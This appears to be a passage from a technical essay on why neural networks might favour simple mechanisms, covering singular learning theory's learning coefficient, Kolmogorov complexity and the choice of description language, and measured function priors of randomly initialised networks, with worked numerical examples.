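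Both explanations fit perfectly, but the first is a line of parameter values with λ = 1/2 and the second is a single point with λ = 1. For d = 0.5 and a flat prior, and ignoring random noise in the data, the odds for the line are about 0.095 × √n, or 9.5 to 1 after 10,000 observations and 95 to 1 after a million.

Jin splits λ into the number of conditions that must hold exactly and how the loss rises when each one is violated. A condition contributes 1/2 if the loss rises with the square of the violation (quadratic), and 1/4 if it rises with the fourth power (quartic). So a mechanism with two quadratic conditions (λ = 1) can lose to one with three quartic conditions (λ = 3/4). The previous section's heuristic of counting constrained weights covers the case where every condition is quadratic, so the tolerances shrink like 1/√n and a mechanism with m conditions has λ = m/2.

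### What survives a new prior or new coordinates

If an analyst changes coordinates and converts the prior along with them, every region keeps its probability, so λ cannot change. Jin proves the stronger result that λ stays the same even if the analyst picks a new prior in the new coordinates. This holds as long as both priors are smooth and nowhere zero, and the change of coordinates and its inverse are both analytic (smooth enough to equal their own Taylor series).

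The requirement that a change of coordinates be smooth in both directions excludes some changes that look harmless. For example, writing a weight as w = u³ gives a smooth, one-to-one map, but its inverse, the cube root, has infinite slope at zero. The loss w² becomes u⁶, and with a flat prior on u, λ drops from 1/2 to 1/6. If we instead convert the flat prior on w to a density on u, that density is proportional to u², which is zero at u = 0, and λ is 1/2 again. The theorem also doesn't cover splitting w into a × b, since many pairs give the same product.

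Any smooth prior density that is positive everywhere gives the same λ. Jin notes that the prior affects the odds between two solutions only through the ratio of its values at those solutions. This ratio is constant, so enough data will outweigh it. In the worker's case, a prior ten times as dense near the point as along the line would make the odds about even at 10,000 observations, but 9.5 to 1 in favor of the line at a million.

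A prior that is zero somewhere behaves differently, and the best-known example is Jeffreys' prior. Its density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sharply the predictions respond to each parameter. It is attractive because analysts who start from different coordinates end up with the same prior. But where a parameter stops affecting the predictions, the determinant is zero and so is the prior. Watanabe states that under Jeffreys' prior, a singular model with d parameters has λ of at least d/2, the value for an ordinary bowl, so degenerate solutions no longer have the advantage of a smaller λ.

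For the worker, Jeffreys' prior, computed from the Fisher information, is proportional to q × |2q − d|, which vanishes along the line q = 0. This raises the line's λ from 1/2 to 1, the same as the point's, so the odds no longer grow with the data. For d = 0.5 they settle at about 3 to 1 in favor of the point, and more data doesn't restore the preference for the line, the explanation with fewer coincidences.

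In this example, Jeffreys' prior spreads probability evenly over the model's predictions, while a flat prior spreads it evenly over the parameters. For claims about neural networks, a prior over the parameters is easier to defend, because training starts from random weights, usually drawn from a smooth density such as a Gaussian. Under such a prior the preference for small λ is real, but it comes from measuring volume in weight space, so someone who wants a neutral prior over functions has no reason to expect it.

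### When the bounded term decides

The theorems describe the limit as n goes to infinity. Suppose two mechanisms, A and B, fit n = 1,000,000 examples equally well, with λ = 12 for A and λ = 10 for B. The sum of the squared weights, ‖w‖², is 100 for A and 200 for B. Each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the prior density is proportional to exp(−‖w‖²/(2σ²)). Assume all other constants are equal.

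B gains (12 − 10) × ln(1,000,000) = 27.6 nats of log odds from its smaller λ, where each nat multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. A gains (200 − 100)/(2σ²) = 50/σ² nats from the prior.

| Prior width σ | B's gain from λ | A's gain from the prior | Favored | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.6 | 50 | A | 5 billion to 1 |
| 1.35 | 27.6 | 27.6 | neither | even |
| 2 | 27.6 | 12.5 | B | 3.7 million to 1 |

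The learning coefficients alone would favor B in every row. The theorem is still correct, but B would catch up only at about 72 billion examples when σ = 1, and at more than 10^43 when σ = 0.5. Keeping the other constants equal also favors A at the larger width. If every condition is strict, A has 24 constraints and B has 20, so doubling σ gives B another 4 × ln 2 = 2.8 nats relative to A.

The two losses also have to be very nearly equal. A difference of 2 in λ contributes 27.6 nats, which is less than 0.00003 nats per example over a million examples, so a difference in loss too small to notice on a training curve can cancel it.

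Specialists know about these limits. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) apply the theory to Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer, by allowing small random errors in the reading of a machine's code. They show that two programs that give the same outputs can have different learning coefficients, so the posterior can favor one mechanism over another that computes the same function. But they also say that the lower-order terms, including the constant ones, may compete with λ log n, and they call the learning coefficient a starting point for the theory. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that in networks with many weights the error at finite n could be exponentially large in the number of parameters.

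Wang and Murfet make the stronger claim that when two solutions have equal loss, the difference in λ entirely determines which one the posterior favors. Their formula has an error term, so this holds only in the limit of large samples. Still, they have experimental evidence that λ is useful at realistic sample sizes. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to judge whether strings of brackets are correctly nested. The training data contained no incorrectly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. On strings of the missing kind, which only a network that checks nesting rejects, 100 networks averaged 31% accuracy.

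Wang and Murfet then added training examples meant to raise λ for one of the two mechanisms. Strings that were almost nested raised λ for nesting networks and hardly changed it for counting networks. All 100 networks retrained on this data learned to count, and average accuracy fell to 0.4%. A second set of examples, meant to raise λ for counting, instead lowered λ for both mechanisms, but more for nesting. Accuracy rose to 50%, as the new difference in λ between the mechanisms would suggest.

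This is good evidence that λ carries information about which solution training reaches. The evidence would be stronger if the added examples could have influenced training only through λ, but that is hard to guarantee. The argument also assumes that gradient descent follows the posterior, a claim Wang and Murfet call a hypothesis.

Their method of measuring λ omits the penalty that a prior centered on zero puts on large weights, which favored A over B at σ = 1. The method samples weights around a trained network, with the influence of the data reduced by a factor β, and multiplies the average rise in loss by nβ. If the volume grows like ε^λ, the average rise is λ/(nβ), so the product recovers λ. To keep the samples close by, the method penalizes distance from the trained weights rather than from zero. A researcher who reports estimates of λ for two mechanisms should therefore also report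 the sum of squared weights for each.

### Skalse's criticism

A more basic objection, and the best known, is Skalse's (2023) argument in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory cannot explain why neural networks generalize well from limited data. The functions a Bayesian learner favors depend on its prior over the parameters and on the map from parameters to functions, and Skalse argues that the theory abstracts away from both. Its theorems imply that the posterior favors small λ, but not that functions with small λ are ones people would consider simple.

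Skalse supports this with a learner that fits polynomials up to degree four using 15 weights. The coefficient of xⁿ is a product of n + 1 weights, so the constant term is a single weight and the coefficient of x⁴ is a product of five. Both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit the only data point, (1, 1). Skalse says that x⁴ has the smaller λ because more directions in weight space leave it unchanged, and that the learner therefore prefers the more complicated function.

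That claim is wrong for this example. The data point constrains only f(1), and the constant term enters f(1) as a single weight. Changing that weight always changes f(1) at the same rate, so none of the perfect fits is a singular point, and λ is 1/2 for all of them. Counting the directions that preserve the whole function doesn't distinguish the two functions either, since both leave 10 of the 15 directions free. In fact, this learner tends toward simple functions. With flat priors between −1 and 1, a product of five weights lies within 0.01 of zero 51% of the time and a single weight only 1% of the time, so high powers of x tend to get tiny coefficients.

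Skalse's original example doesn't support the conclusion that the choice of parameterization alone can determine which function counts as simpler under the theory, but a smaller example does. It uses the same data point and the functions f(x) = a³ + (1 − b³)x⁴, which fit perfectly whenever a = b. At a = b = 1 the function is the constant 1, with λ = 1/2, and at a = b = 0 it is x⁴, with λ = 1/3, so x⁴ dominates in the limit. Swapping the two coefficients gives f(x) = (1 − b³) + a³x⁴. The learner can still express exactly the same functions, but the constant now has λ = 1/3 and x⁴ has λ = 1/2.

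In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet accepted that such models exist. Murfet said that λ measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct parameter within a given model, and that it was never meant to measure a function's simplicity in the abstract, as the length of the shortest program that computes it does. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to explaining how models with more parameters than data can generalize at all, but agreed that it does not yet explain why neural networks in particular do so on real data, and that some introductions had left readers with the wrong impression.

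Liam Carroll, who wrote one of those introductions, called the polynomial example pathological and expected λ to track program length reasonably well in practice. Skalse expects this too, at least for neural networks, but regards it as an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the theory's theorems. Another commenter instead defended λ by arguing that complexity relative to the loss landscape should matter because learning happens in the weights, and that a function's abstract complexity may have little to do with what a network learns.

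Skalse also objects that the most singular points dominate the posterior only in the limit of infinite data and only if the loss is analytic, which it is not in networks with ReLU units. The loss a²b² shows how slow convergence to this limit can be. Its most singular point is a = b = 0, where the two lines of perfect fits cross. With a million examples, the relevant region is the set of weights with excess loss below one millionth, and only about 42% of its volume has both a and b within 0.1 of zero.

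Skalse would rather study the map from parameters to functions directly, which amounts to measuring the function prior. This would have revealed the 8 to 1 preference for "off" in the two-factor network, which λ did not show. But the result still depends on the distribution from which the weights are drawn, and calling the favored functions simple requires a language for measuring simplicity.

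## Choosing the language in which simplicity is measured

A mechanism is usually considered simple if it has a short description, but the length of a description depends on the language. Kolmogorov complexity is the best-known attempt to avoid this problem. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and a theorem limits how much the choice of programming language can change that length. The limit is loose enough that the simpler of two mechanisms in one reasonable language can be the more complex one in another.

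### Program length as a prior

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. The program runs on a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can simulate any other, and choosing the machine amounts to choosing a programming language. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a program that prints a million random digits must contain nearly all of them. The complexity of a mechanism is the length of the shortest program that produces the same outputs as the mechanism from the same inputs.

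Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, describe the universal prior, which gives a hypothesis h the probability 2^(−K(h)). Each extra bit of K(h) halves the probability. These probabilities add up to at most one if no program is the beginning of another. Bayesian prediction with this prior is called Solomonoff induction, after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in 1964. The prior can also be defined as the probability that the machine produces a given output when it is fed random bits. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains that the two definitions agree up to a constant factor.

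No algorithm can compute K for every string, so researchers estimate it by compression, both for Boolean functions and for the strategies of trained transformers.

### How a 10-bit advantage can reverse

The invariance theorem states that for any two universal languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

Putting an interpreter for language B, written in language A, in front of a program in B gives a program in A. The shortest description of a string in A is therefore longer than the shortest in B by at most the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every string. The same bound holds with A and B swapped, using an interpreter for A written in B. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses LISP and Python as its example and remarks that the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings.

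A comparison of two mechanisms is different because their descriptions have a fixed length. If a new language made every description longer by the same number of bits, the odds would stay the same. But the theorem also allows one description to become c bits longer while the other becomes c bits shorter, which changes the odds by a factor of 2^(2c). Suppose that language A has a word for directions and language B has a word for coins:

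| Language | "Move right" | "Reach the coin" | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 bits | 50 bits | 1,024 to 1 for "move right" |
| B | 45 bits | 35 bits | 1,024 to 1 for "reach the coin" |

In A, the description of "move right" is 10 bits shorter than its rival's, which makes "move right" 2^10 = 1,024 times as probable. In B, the rival has the same advantage. Neither description's length changed by more than 15 bits between A and B, which is less than two characters of ordinary text.

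An advantage is safe from reversal only if it is larger than 2c bits, so 2c is the counterpart of the flip point for the width of a prior. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, quote Kolmogorov's guess that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Kolmogorov found a difference of that size acceptable for measuring the text of *War and Peace*, which would take millions of bits. But if c is 300, a mechanism's advocate can ignore the choice of language only if the mechanism's advantage is more than 600 bits.

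Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that the order of the choices matters. If we fix two languages and then let a string grow, its complexities per symbol in the two languages converge. But when the string is fixed before we choose the languages, as it is when we compare two given mechanisms, the difference can be any size.

The theorem also assumes that we have already encoded the object as a string. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026), which applies complexity measures to human concepts, argues that the theorem only moves the arbitrary choice from the language to this encoding. For example, "reach the coin" is easy to write down if a level of the coin game is encoded as a list of objects, but if the level is a grid of pixels, the program must also specify what a coin looks like.

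### Languages made to order

Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves that for any finite data and any finite set of hypotheses that fit the data, a suitable universal language can put the hypotheses in any order. The proof works by building the language. For the coin game, start with A and define a new language D with two rules:

- The one-bit program 0 computes "reach the coin".
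- If a program begins with 1, D runs the rest of it as a program in A.

D can express everything A can, so it is universal. "Reach the coin" now takes 1 bit and "move right" takes at most 41, so the odds for "reach the coin" can be as high as 2^40, or about a trillion to one. To rank a longer list of hypotheses, the designer reserves a short code for each one and gives the shortest to the favorite. The data don't affect the ranking because every hypothesis on the list already fits them.

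It is hard to say why D looks rigged without already preferring another language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers someone who has seen ten zeros and wonders what comes next. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, because the second program needs a counter. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second sequence is simpler. For example, the machine's basic instruction might print 0 the first ten times it runs and 1 after that. Repeating this instruction prints ten zeros and then ones, and a program that prints zeros forever needs a counter.

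The name comes from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald observed so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, just as every training level fits both mechanisms in the coin game.

Comparing the sizes of function families doesn't help either. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider functions on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19, and three observations: 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Both f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fit, but f₁ sends 0 to 0 and f₂ sends it to 9. Membership in a small family doesn't favor f₁, because the family of straight lines and a family of cubics containing f₂ each have 361 members. Without a prior preference for lines, the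 two cases are formally symmetric, even though the cubic family may seem tailored to the data.

Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for any string there is a machine on which the string has complexity 1, but regard such machines as pathological. They would call a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine. They admit that no such agreement exists and that looking for the most natural reference machine is circular. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes Markus Müller's attempt to identify natural machines by how easily machines simulate each other, but the resulting equations had no solution.

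The short-interpreter test is also too coarse for comparing mechanisms. An interpreter for D written in A needs only the 50-bit program for "reach the coin" and some code that checks the first bit, so a test that allows interpreters of several hundred bits could accept D. Such a test would rule out a language with *War and Peace* built in, but not one with a built-in preference between two short mechanisms.

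Ebtekar and colleagues give up on a neutral language and measure the length of a program that has access to all the information the predictor already has, which they call its information vantage point. A huge software library then counts as simple if a short command can download it. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains information about the data that is missing from the vantage point. This measure works well for a person deciding what to believe, but a claim about training concerns what a network favors, and a network with random weights does not necessarily favor what its designer can easily look up.

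### Whether more data removes the choice

The standard reply is that the choice of language stops mattering as data accumulate. By the invariance theorem, each universal prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other universal prior gives it. Neth explains that, by a classic theorem, the predictions of any two such priors therefore almost surely converge. Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that the language matters only for short sequences, and suggest making these long by putting existing scientific knowledge in front of them.

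Neth objects that universal priors are not computable, so a real agent has to use an approximation, and computable approximations need not converge. The argument uses a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which takes any computable prior and builds an infinite sequence by always adding the bit that is less likely to come next under that prior. An algorithm can produce this sequence, yet the prior gives it probability zero, because each bit after the first has a probability of at most 50% given the bits before it. A second approximation may give the same sequence a positive probability. When two priors differ on which sequences have probability zero, they may never converge, and shared evidence can even drive them toward maximal disagreement.

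So a defender of universal priors can have guaranteed convergence or a computable prior, but not both. Neth shows only that convergence can fail. Putnam's sequence is designed to defeat one particular prior, so it is less clear how often this matters.

A more basic problem for claims about mechanisms arises even with exact universal priors, because the theorem covers only predictions of the sequence that the learner observes. Ordinary levels of the coin game have a Bayes factor of 1, so they never change the odds between the two mechanisms. After a million of them, a learner using A still favors "move right" by 1,024 to 1, and a learner using B still favors "reach the coin" by 1,024 to 1. The learners agree about the next ordinary level but disagree about a level where the coin has moved. This is consistent with the theorem, because levels that never occur are not part of the sequence. More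 data will help only if it includes levels on which the two mechanisms behave differently.

### Agents that choose their own data

When a learner only predicts, a bad language does limited damage. Leike and Hutter note that changing the language changes the bound on the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. They show that no such guarantee exists for an agent whose actions affect what it observes. Their example is AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which puts a universal prior on all computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

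They construct a "dogmatic prior". They take any computable policy, however poor, and define an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever deviates, the environment gives zero reward forever. The prior weights this environment and the ordinary universal mixture of environments in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small number.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01. The agent is about 99% sure that deviating leads to zero reward forever, so it expects at most about 0.0099 from any deviation. It will stick with the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01. In a game that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, the agent might keep following a policy that earns an average of 1/3 and never try random guessing, which would earn 1/2.

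Experience does not correct the mistake, because the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations while the agent follows the policy, so their relative odds never change. Two mechanisms that agree on all training data pose the same problem, except that here the agent's own behavior keeps it from seeing the data that would distinguish the two hypotheses.

The language behind this prior does not have to look extreme. With ε = 0.01, running ordinary programs in it takes only 7 extra bits. Running its programs in an ordinary language takes a longer interpreter, because that interpreter has to contain the policy.

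Leike and Hutter discuss extra exploration as a remedy. One such method eventually performs well on average whatever the language, but it has to take actions that it expects will lose it a lot of reward. Practical reinforcement learning differs greatly from AIXI and usually includes some random exploration, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that experience will remove an agent's initial bias.

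### The architecture as the language

Researchers can avoid an arbitrary choice of language by using the one that the network's architecture defines. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) compares Bayesian learning over a network's weights with Bayesian learning over programs, treating the weights as the program and the architecture as the machine that runs it.

The universal prior can be derived without assuming a preference for simplicity. If all programs of exactly 100 bits are equally probable, and a mechanism needs only the first 40 bits, then at least 2^60 programs compute it, because the other 60 bits can take any values. A mechanism that needs 50 bits has about 2^50 programs. The first mechanism is therefore about 1,024 times as probable as the second, which is the same ratio that 2^(−K) gives when K is the number of bits a mechanism needs.

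In a network, weights that hardly affect the output play the part of the unused bits. Bushnaq assumes a uniform prior over a box of possible weights and defines the complexity of a function as

C = −log₂(volume of weights that give nearly the same function / volume of the box)

"Nearly the same" means that the log-probabilities of the outputs differ by at most ε on every possible input. C is therefore the negative logarithm of the function prior, with tolerance ε. The learning coefficient from the previous section uses the average error on the training distribution, where "move right" and "reach the coin" perform equally well. C can differ between them because it covers all inputs.

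Bushnaq proves that over N examples, the learner's total prediction error is at most C + Nε bits more than that of any function the network can compute. If a function takes up a fraction 2^(−1000) of the box, C is 1,000. With a million examples and ε = 0.0001, the learner's total error is then at most 1,000 + 100 bits more than that function's, or about 0.001 bits per example. The proof does not assume that all examples come from one distribution, so the bound still holds if the coins start to move halfway through.

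But the bound limits only the total error, so it allows a serious mistake when two hypotheses first make different predictions. Suppose C is 20 bits smaller for "move right" than for "reach the coin", and the training levels never distinguish them. When the coin first moves, the learner gives the correct answer a probability of about one in a million. This adds 20 bits to the total error, which is well within the bound. Unlike a learner that keeps updating, a network whose weights no longer change will not correct itself afterwards.

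The proof also assumes Bayesian learning instead of gradient descent. And it does not show that functions with a small C have short programs. For that, Bushnaq offers two conjectures:

- An ordinary computer can imitate the network at the cost of a fixed number of bits, which describe the architecture. Bushnaq expects something like this to be true.
- The network can imitate an ordinary computer at a fixed cost. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures, since the definition of a network is broad enough to include a family of polynomials.

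The second conjecture might hold for networks that can run general programs, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq tried to prove it for them and failed, because it is hard to ensure that unused weights don't interfere with the computation, whatever values they take. (The count of constrained weights in the section on prior width had the same weakness.) The attempts left the program length multiplied by a factor greater than one. If that factor can't be removed, translation adds more bits to longer programs instead of a constant number. A factor of 1.1, for example, would add 4 bits to a 40-bit program and 1,000 bits to a 10,000-bit program.

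Ebtekar and colleagues also consider it an open question whether weight space favors all short programs. They do cite a proof that functions a much narrower network could compute take up disproportionately large regions of a wide network's weight space. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proposes a link through the size of the weights instead of volume in weight space, and argues that keeping weights small is already a strong prior for short programs.

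Even if both of Bushnaq's conjectures are true, two constants remain: the length of the architecture's description and the number of bits needed to specify a general-purpose computer in the network's weights. Bushnaq does not estimate either for a real network. Someone who argues that "move right" is simpler because it is shorter in English or Python needs both constants to apply that argument to a network, since they could easily outweigh an advantage of a few dozen bits.

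The claim that random weights favor simple functions can also be circular. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity, because some code always gives the shortest descriptions to the most probable items. In every network, therefore, random weights favor functions that are simple in the network's own language. Pakman and colleagues similarly call explanations of good generalization by volume either tautological or ill-defined. To test whether random weights favor simple functions, researchers must measure simplicity in some other way, such as by the size of a compressed file.

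## Measuring what an architecture favors before training

On small networks, researchers can test directly whether random weights favor simple functions. They draw the weights many times, record the function the network computes each time, and compare how often each function appears with how well it compresses. The results depend heavily on the activation function, the fixed curve that turns a unit's total input into its output.

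### Counting functions

The method works best on functions a computer can write out in full. A Boolean function of n bits assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 2^n possible inputs, so listing its outputs in a fixed order gives a string that identifies it. For two bits, the inputs are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the string 0110 stands for the function that outputs 1 only when the bits differ. For seven bits, there are 128 inputs and 2^128 functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38.

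In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured the function prior of a network with 10 layers of 40 units on this seven-bit system. For each setting, they drew all the weights 10^8 times from a normal distribution centered on zero. The share of draws that produce a function f estimates its prior mass, P(f).

The preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) measures complexity with a form of Lempel-Ziv compression, which builds a dictionary of the patterns in a string. The formula counts the patterns in the string read forwards and then backwards, and multiplies the average of the two counts by log₂ 128 = 7. A constant string has complexity 7 by definition, and the highest value in a random sample of strings was 179. This measure depends on a choice of description language, and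 it would give different values if the inputs were in another order. The team repeated the measurement with two other measures, the balance of 0s and 1s and the size of the shortest logical formula, and the main results looked the same.

### One network at two weight scales

The main experiment used tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The team varied the weight scale σw from 1 to 8. This scale is the standard deviation of the bell curve, which is also the width of the prior.

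At scale 1, the function prior closely followed Zipf's law, with the r-th most common function having a probability of about 1/(89r). Each extra bit of complexity roughly halved a function's probability. But P(K), the total probability of all functions with complexity K, was nearly constant across K, so a random network was about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity.

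At scale 8, no function appeared twice in 10^8 draws, and nearly all the functions that appeared were complex. Yet the prior still strongly favored individual simple functions. The team estimates that the simplest were each about 10^25 times as likely as the average function.

That figure is an extrapolation. The average function has probability 2^−128, or about 3 × 10^−39, so even with an advantage of 10^25, a constant function would appear only about once in 30 trillion draws. The team extended the measured part of the curve down to low complexity and checked the approach on five-bit functions, of which there are only 4.3 billion. In that smaller set, the constant functions did appear at scale 8.

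The team then trained networks at both scales on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set. The team used 1,000 random starts for each of several target functions.

| | Scale 1 | Scale 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior over complexity, P(K) | nearly flat | rises steeply with K |
| Function usually learned | simpler than the target | more complex than the target |
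| Errors on new inputs, simple target | few | many more |
| Errors on new inputs, very complex target | many | many |

A learner that picks at random among the functions that fit the training data does no better than a coin toss on new inputs. A further test used 100 training inputs and one fairly simple target, and varied only the scale of the starting weights while keeping the architecture and data the same. The 10,000 samples at scale 8 included no solution with complexity below about 70, and the samples at scale 1 included none above it.

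Mingard and colleagues could predict most of this from the prior. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits a random training set of m examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs survives about once in 850 cases. Multiplying P(K) by this factor, for the most accurate functions at each complexity, gave a distribution close to that of the trained networks at both scales. (Whether trained networks really sample from this prior is a separate question.)

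### Why an advantage of 10^25 is not enough

There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so complex functions far outnumber simple ones. Half of all 128-bit strings can be shortened by at most one bit. If each of the functions these strings represent had only a tenth of the average probability, their total probability would still be 5%. At scale 8, the two constant functions have a total probability of about 6 × 10^−14.

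In general, suppose that a function's probability falls as 2^(−aK), where a is the strength of the bias. Multiplying by the number of functions gives

P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K)

When a is 1, the two effects cancel and P(K) is flat. For any smaller a, P(K) grows exponentially with complexity. This table compares functions of 20 bits with functions of 100 bits:

| Strength a | One simple function against one complex function | All complex functions against all simple ones |
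|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^24 to 1 | even |
| 0.9 | 5 × 10^21 to 1 | 256 to 1 |
| 0.65 | 5 × 10^15 to 1 | 270 million to 1 |
| 0 | even | 10^24 to 1 |

The row for 0.65 roughly matches scale 8, because 10^25 is about 2^83 and an ideal complexity measure would spread this over 128 bits.

One column of odds compares a mechanism with a single rival, and the other compares it with all more complicated rules together. If "move right" is 10 bits shorter than a particular rival, it is 1,024 times as probable when a is 1 and still about 90 times as probable when a is 0.65. Weakening the bias shrinks that advantage but doesn't reverse it. But the claim that the network will learn "move right" rather than any more complicated rule compares one function with a huge family, and a modest fall in a can make the family more probable than the function.

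A stronger bias would not necessarily improve learning. In the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) proves that efficient learning requires a prior close to Zipf's law. With a flatter prior, some error always remains on new inputs, and with a steeper one, the network underfits many targets.

### Order, chaos and ReLU

The weight scale of a tanh network determines whether each layer shrinks or stretches small differences between inputs. When the weights are small, each layer shrinks the differences, and after many layers the network gives nearly the same output for every input. Physicists call this the ordered regime. Above a threshold, near scale 1 for wide networks with small biases, each layer stretches small differences, and the network is in the chaotic regime. In a very wide network at scale 8, each layer roughly doubles the distance between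 two nearly identical signals, so ten layers can increase it more than a thousandfold. Inputs that differ in a single bit then get almost unrelated outputs.

According to a derivation in the preprint, as the width, depth and weight scale all go to infinity, the output for each input becomes an independent fair coin toss, so every function on 128 possible inputs has the same probability, 2^−128. Greater depth also moves a finite network toward equal probabilities, and Mingard and colleagues found that the preference for simple functions weakened as they added layers at the larger weight scales.

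A ReLU unit outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so larger weights mostly scale up the network's output. Changing the weight scale barely changed the ReLU network's function prior, which was very close to that of the tanh network at scale 1.

The effect of widening the prior over weights therefore depends on the case. In the calculation that counts constrained weights, a wider prior favors the mechanism with fewer constraints. It changes almost nothing in the ReLU network, and in the deep tanh network it moves probability toward complex functions. A wide prior is not enough reason to expect simple mechanisms unless the activation function is also specified.

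### Simple functions that rarely appear

The measured preference for simplicity is an upper limit on a function's probability. P(f) is at most about 2^(−aK + b), where K is the function's complexity and a and b are constant for a given network and complexity measure. Complex functions therefore have low probability, but some simple functions can too.

In the preprint's five-bit example, the string 0011 repeated eight times represents the function that copies the fourth bit, and 1001 repeated eight times represents the function that checks whether the fourth and fifth bits are equal. Both strings are highly regular, but the second function never appeared in 10^8 random draws. Networks trained on 16 of the 32 inputs also had trouble learning it, and they did worse than chance on parity (whether the number of ones is even or odd). When trained on 100 of the 128 seven-bit inputs, the networks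 learned both functions well.

Mingard's thesis suggests why. It proves that each network of a simplified kind, with discrete weights, corresponds to a standard type of logical formula, a list of conditions joined by "or" in which each condition joins bits by "and". The function prior of this simplified network exponentially favors functions with short formulas. Copying the fourth bit takes one condition that mentions one bit. Checking that two bits are equal takes two conditions, "both are 1" and "both are 0", for four mentions in all. Parity of five bits is short to describe in English, but its formula takes 16 conditions that each mention all five bits, for 80 mentions. This ranking agrees with the difficulty that the ordinary networks had, although they are not of the simplified kind.

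### Choosing the activation to change the bias

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, extended the measurements to functions of continuous inputs. They gave networks random weights, evaluated each one on a grid of points and treated the outputs as an image. One of their measures of complexity was the average frequency of the waves that make up this image. Two others used polynomials and compression, and all of them agreed closely. They found that random networks prefer a particular level of complexity, which depends on their components:

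| Component | Complexity of the random functions |
|---|---|
| ReLU | low at every depth and weight scale tested |
| GELU, Swish and SELU (relatives of ReLU) | low, rising slightly with depth and weight scale |
| Tanh, sine and Gaussian | rises steeply with depth and weight scale |
| Layer normalization (rescaling each layer's signals to a standard size) | no longer depends on weight scale |
| Residual connections (adding a layer's input to its output) | stays low at any depth |
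| Gating (multiplying signals together) | higher, even with ReLU |
| Number of units per layer | no effect |

The team also built a network with no preference among frequencies. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless on new data.

They then trained networks on a task with adjustable complexity. Each input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and its label depended on the remainder when their sum was divided by M. A smaller M makes the label alternate faster as the sum increases. ReLU networks learned the rule for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 they could fit the training data perfectly and still failed on new examples. Some networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units learned all three versions, provided the team tuned a constant that multiplies the input of every unit. The best constant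 was larger for labels that alternate faster. Some activations failed at every value of the constant, so matching the complexity of the target is not enough for a network to learn the rule.

A second task is the closest counterpart to the coin game. Each image showed a handwritten digit next to a colored band, and the label was proportional both to the digit and to the strength of the color, so a network could fit the training data using either one. The researchers then tested the networks on images where only the digit or only the color predicted the label. With a small multiplying constant, networks relied on the color, which has the simpler relation to the label. Accuracy on the digit was highest at an intermediate constant and fell at larger ones. The training data were the same throughout, so changing this constant in the architecture affected which mechanism the networks learned.

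Teney and colleagues attribute this to the function prior, since the constant acts like a rescaling of the weights. They also say that the constant has no side effects on optimization. That claim seems too strong, because the same weight update changes the function more when the constant is larger, so some of the effect may come from training.

In their next study, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues examined when a preference for simplicity helps. They had a computer design the activation function, which they represented by its height at about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the activation held fixed. An outer loop then adjusted the activation to improve accuracy on held-out data, using new random weights and a new split of the data each time so that the activation would work in later training runs.

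- On four standard sets of images, the designed activations were hardly better than ReLU at classification. When the search started from ReLU, it arrived at a curve much like GELU, which practitioners already use widely.
- When the network had to predict the class of the same images as a number (for a handwritten digit, its value), the designed activations were clearly better, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.
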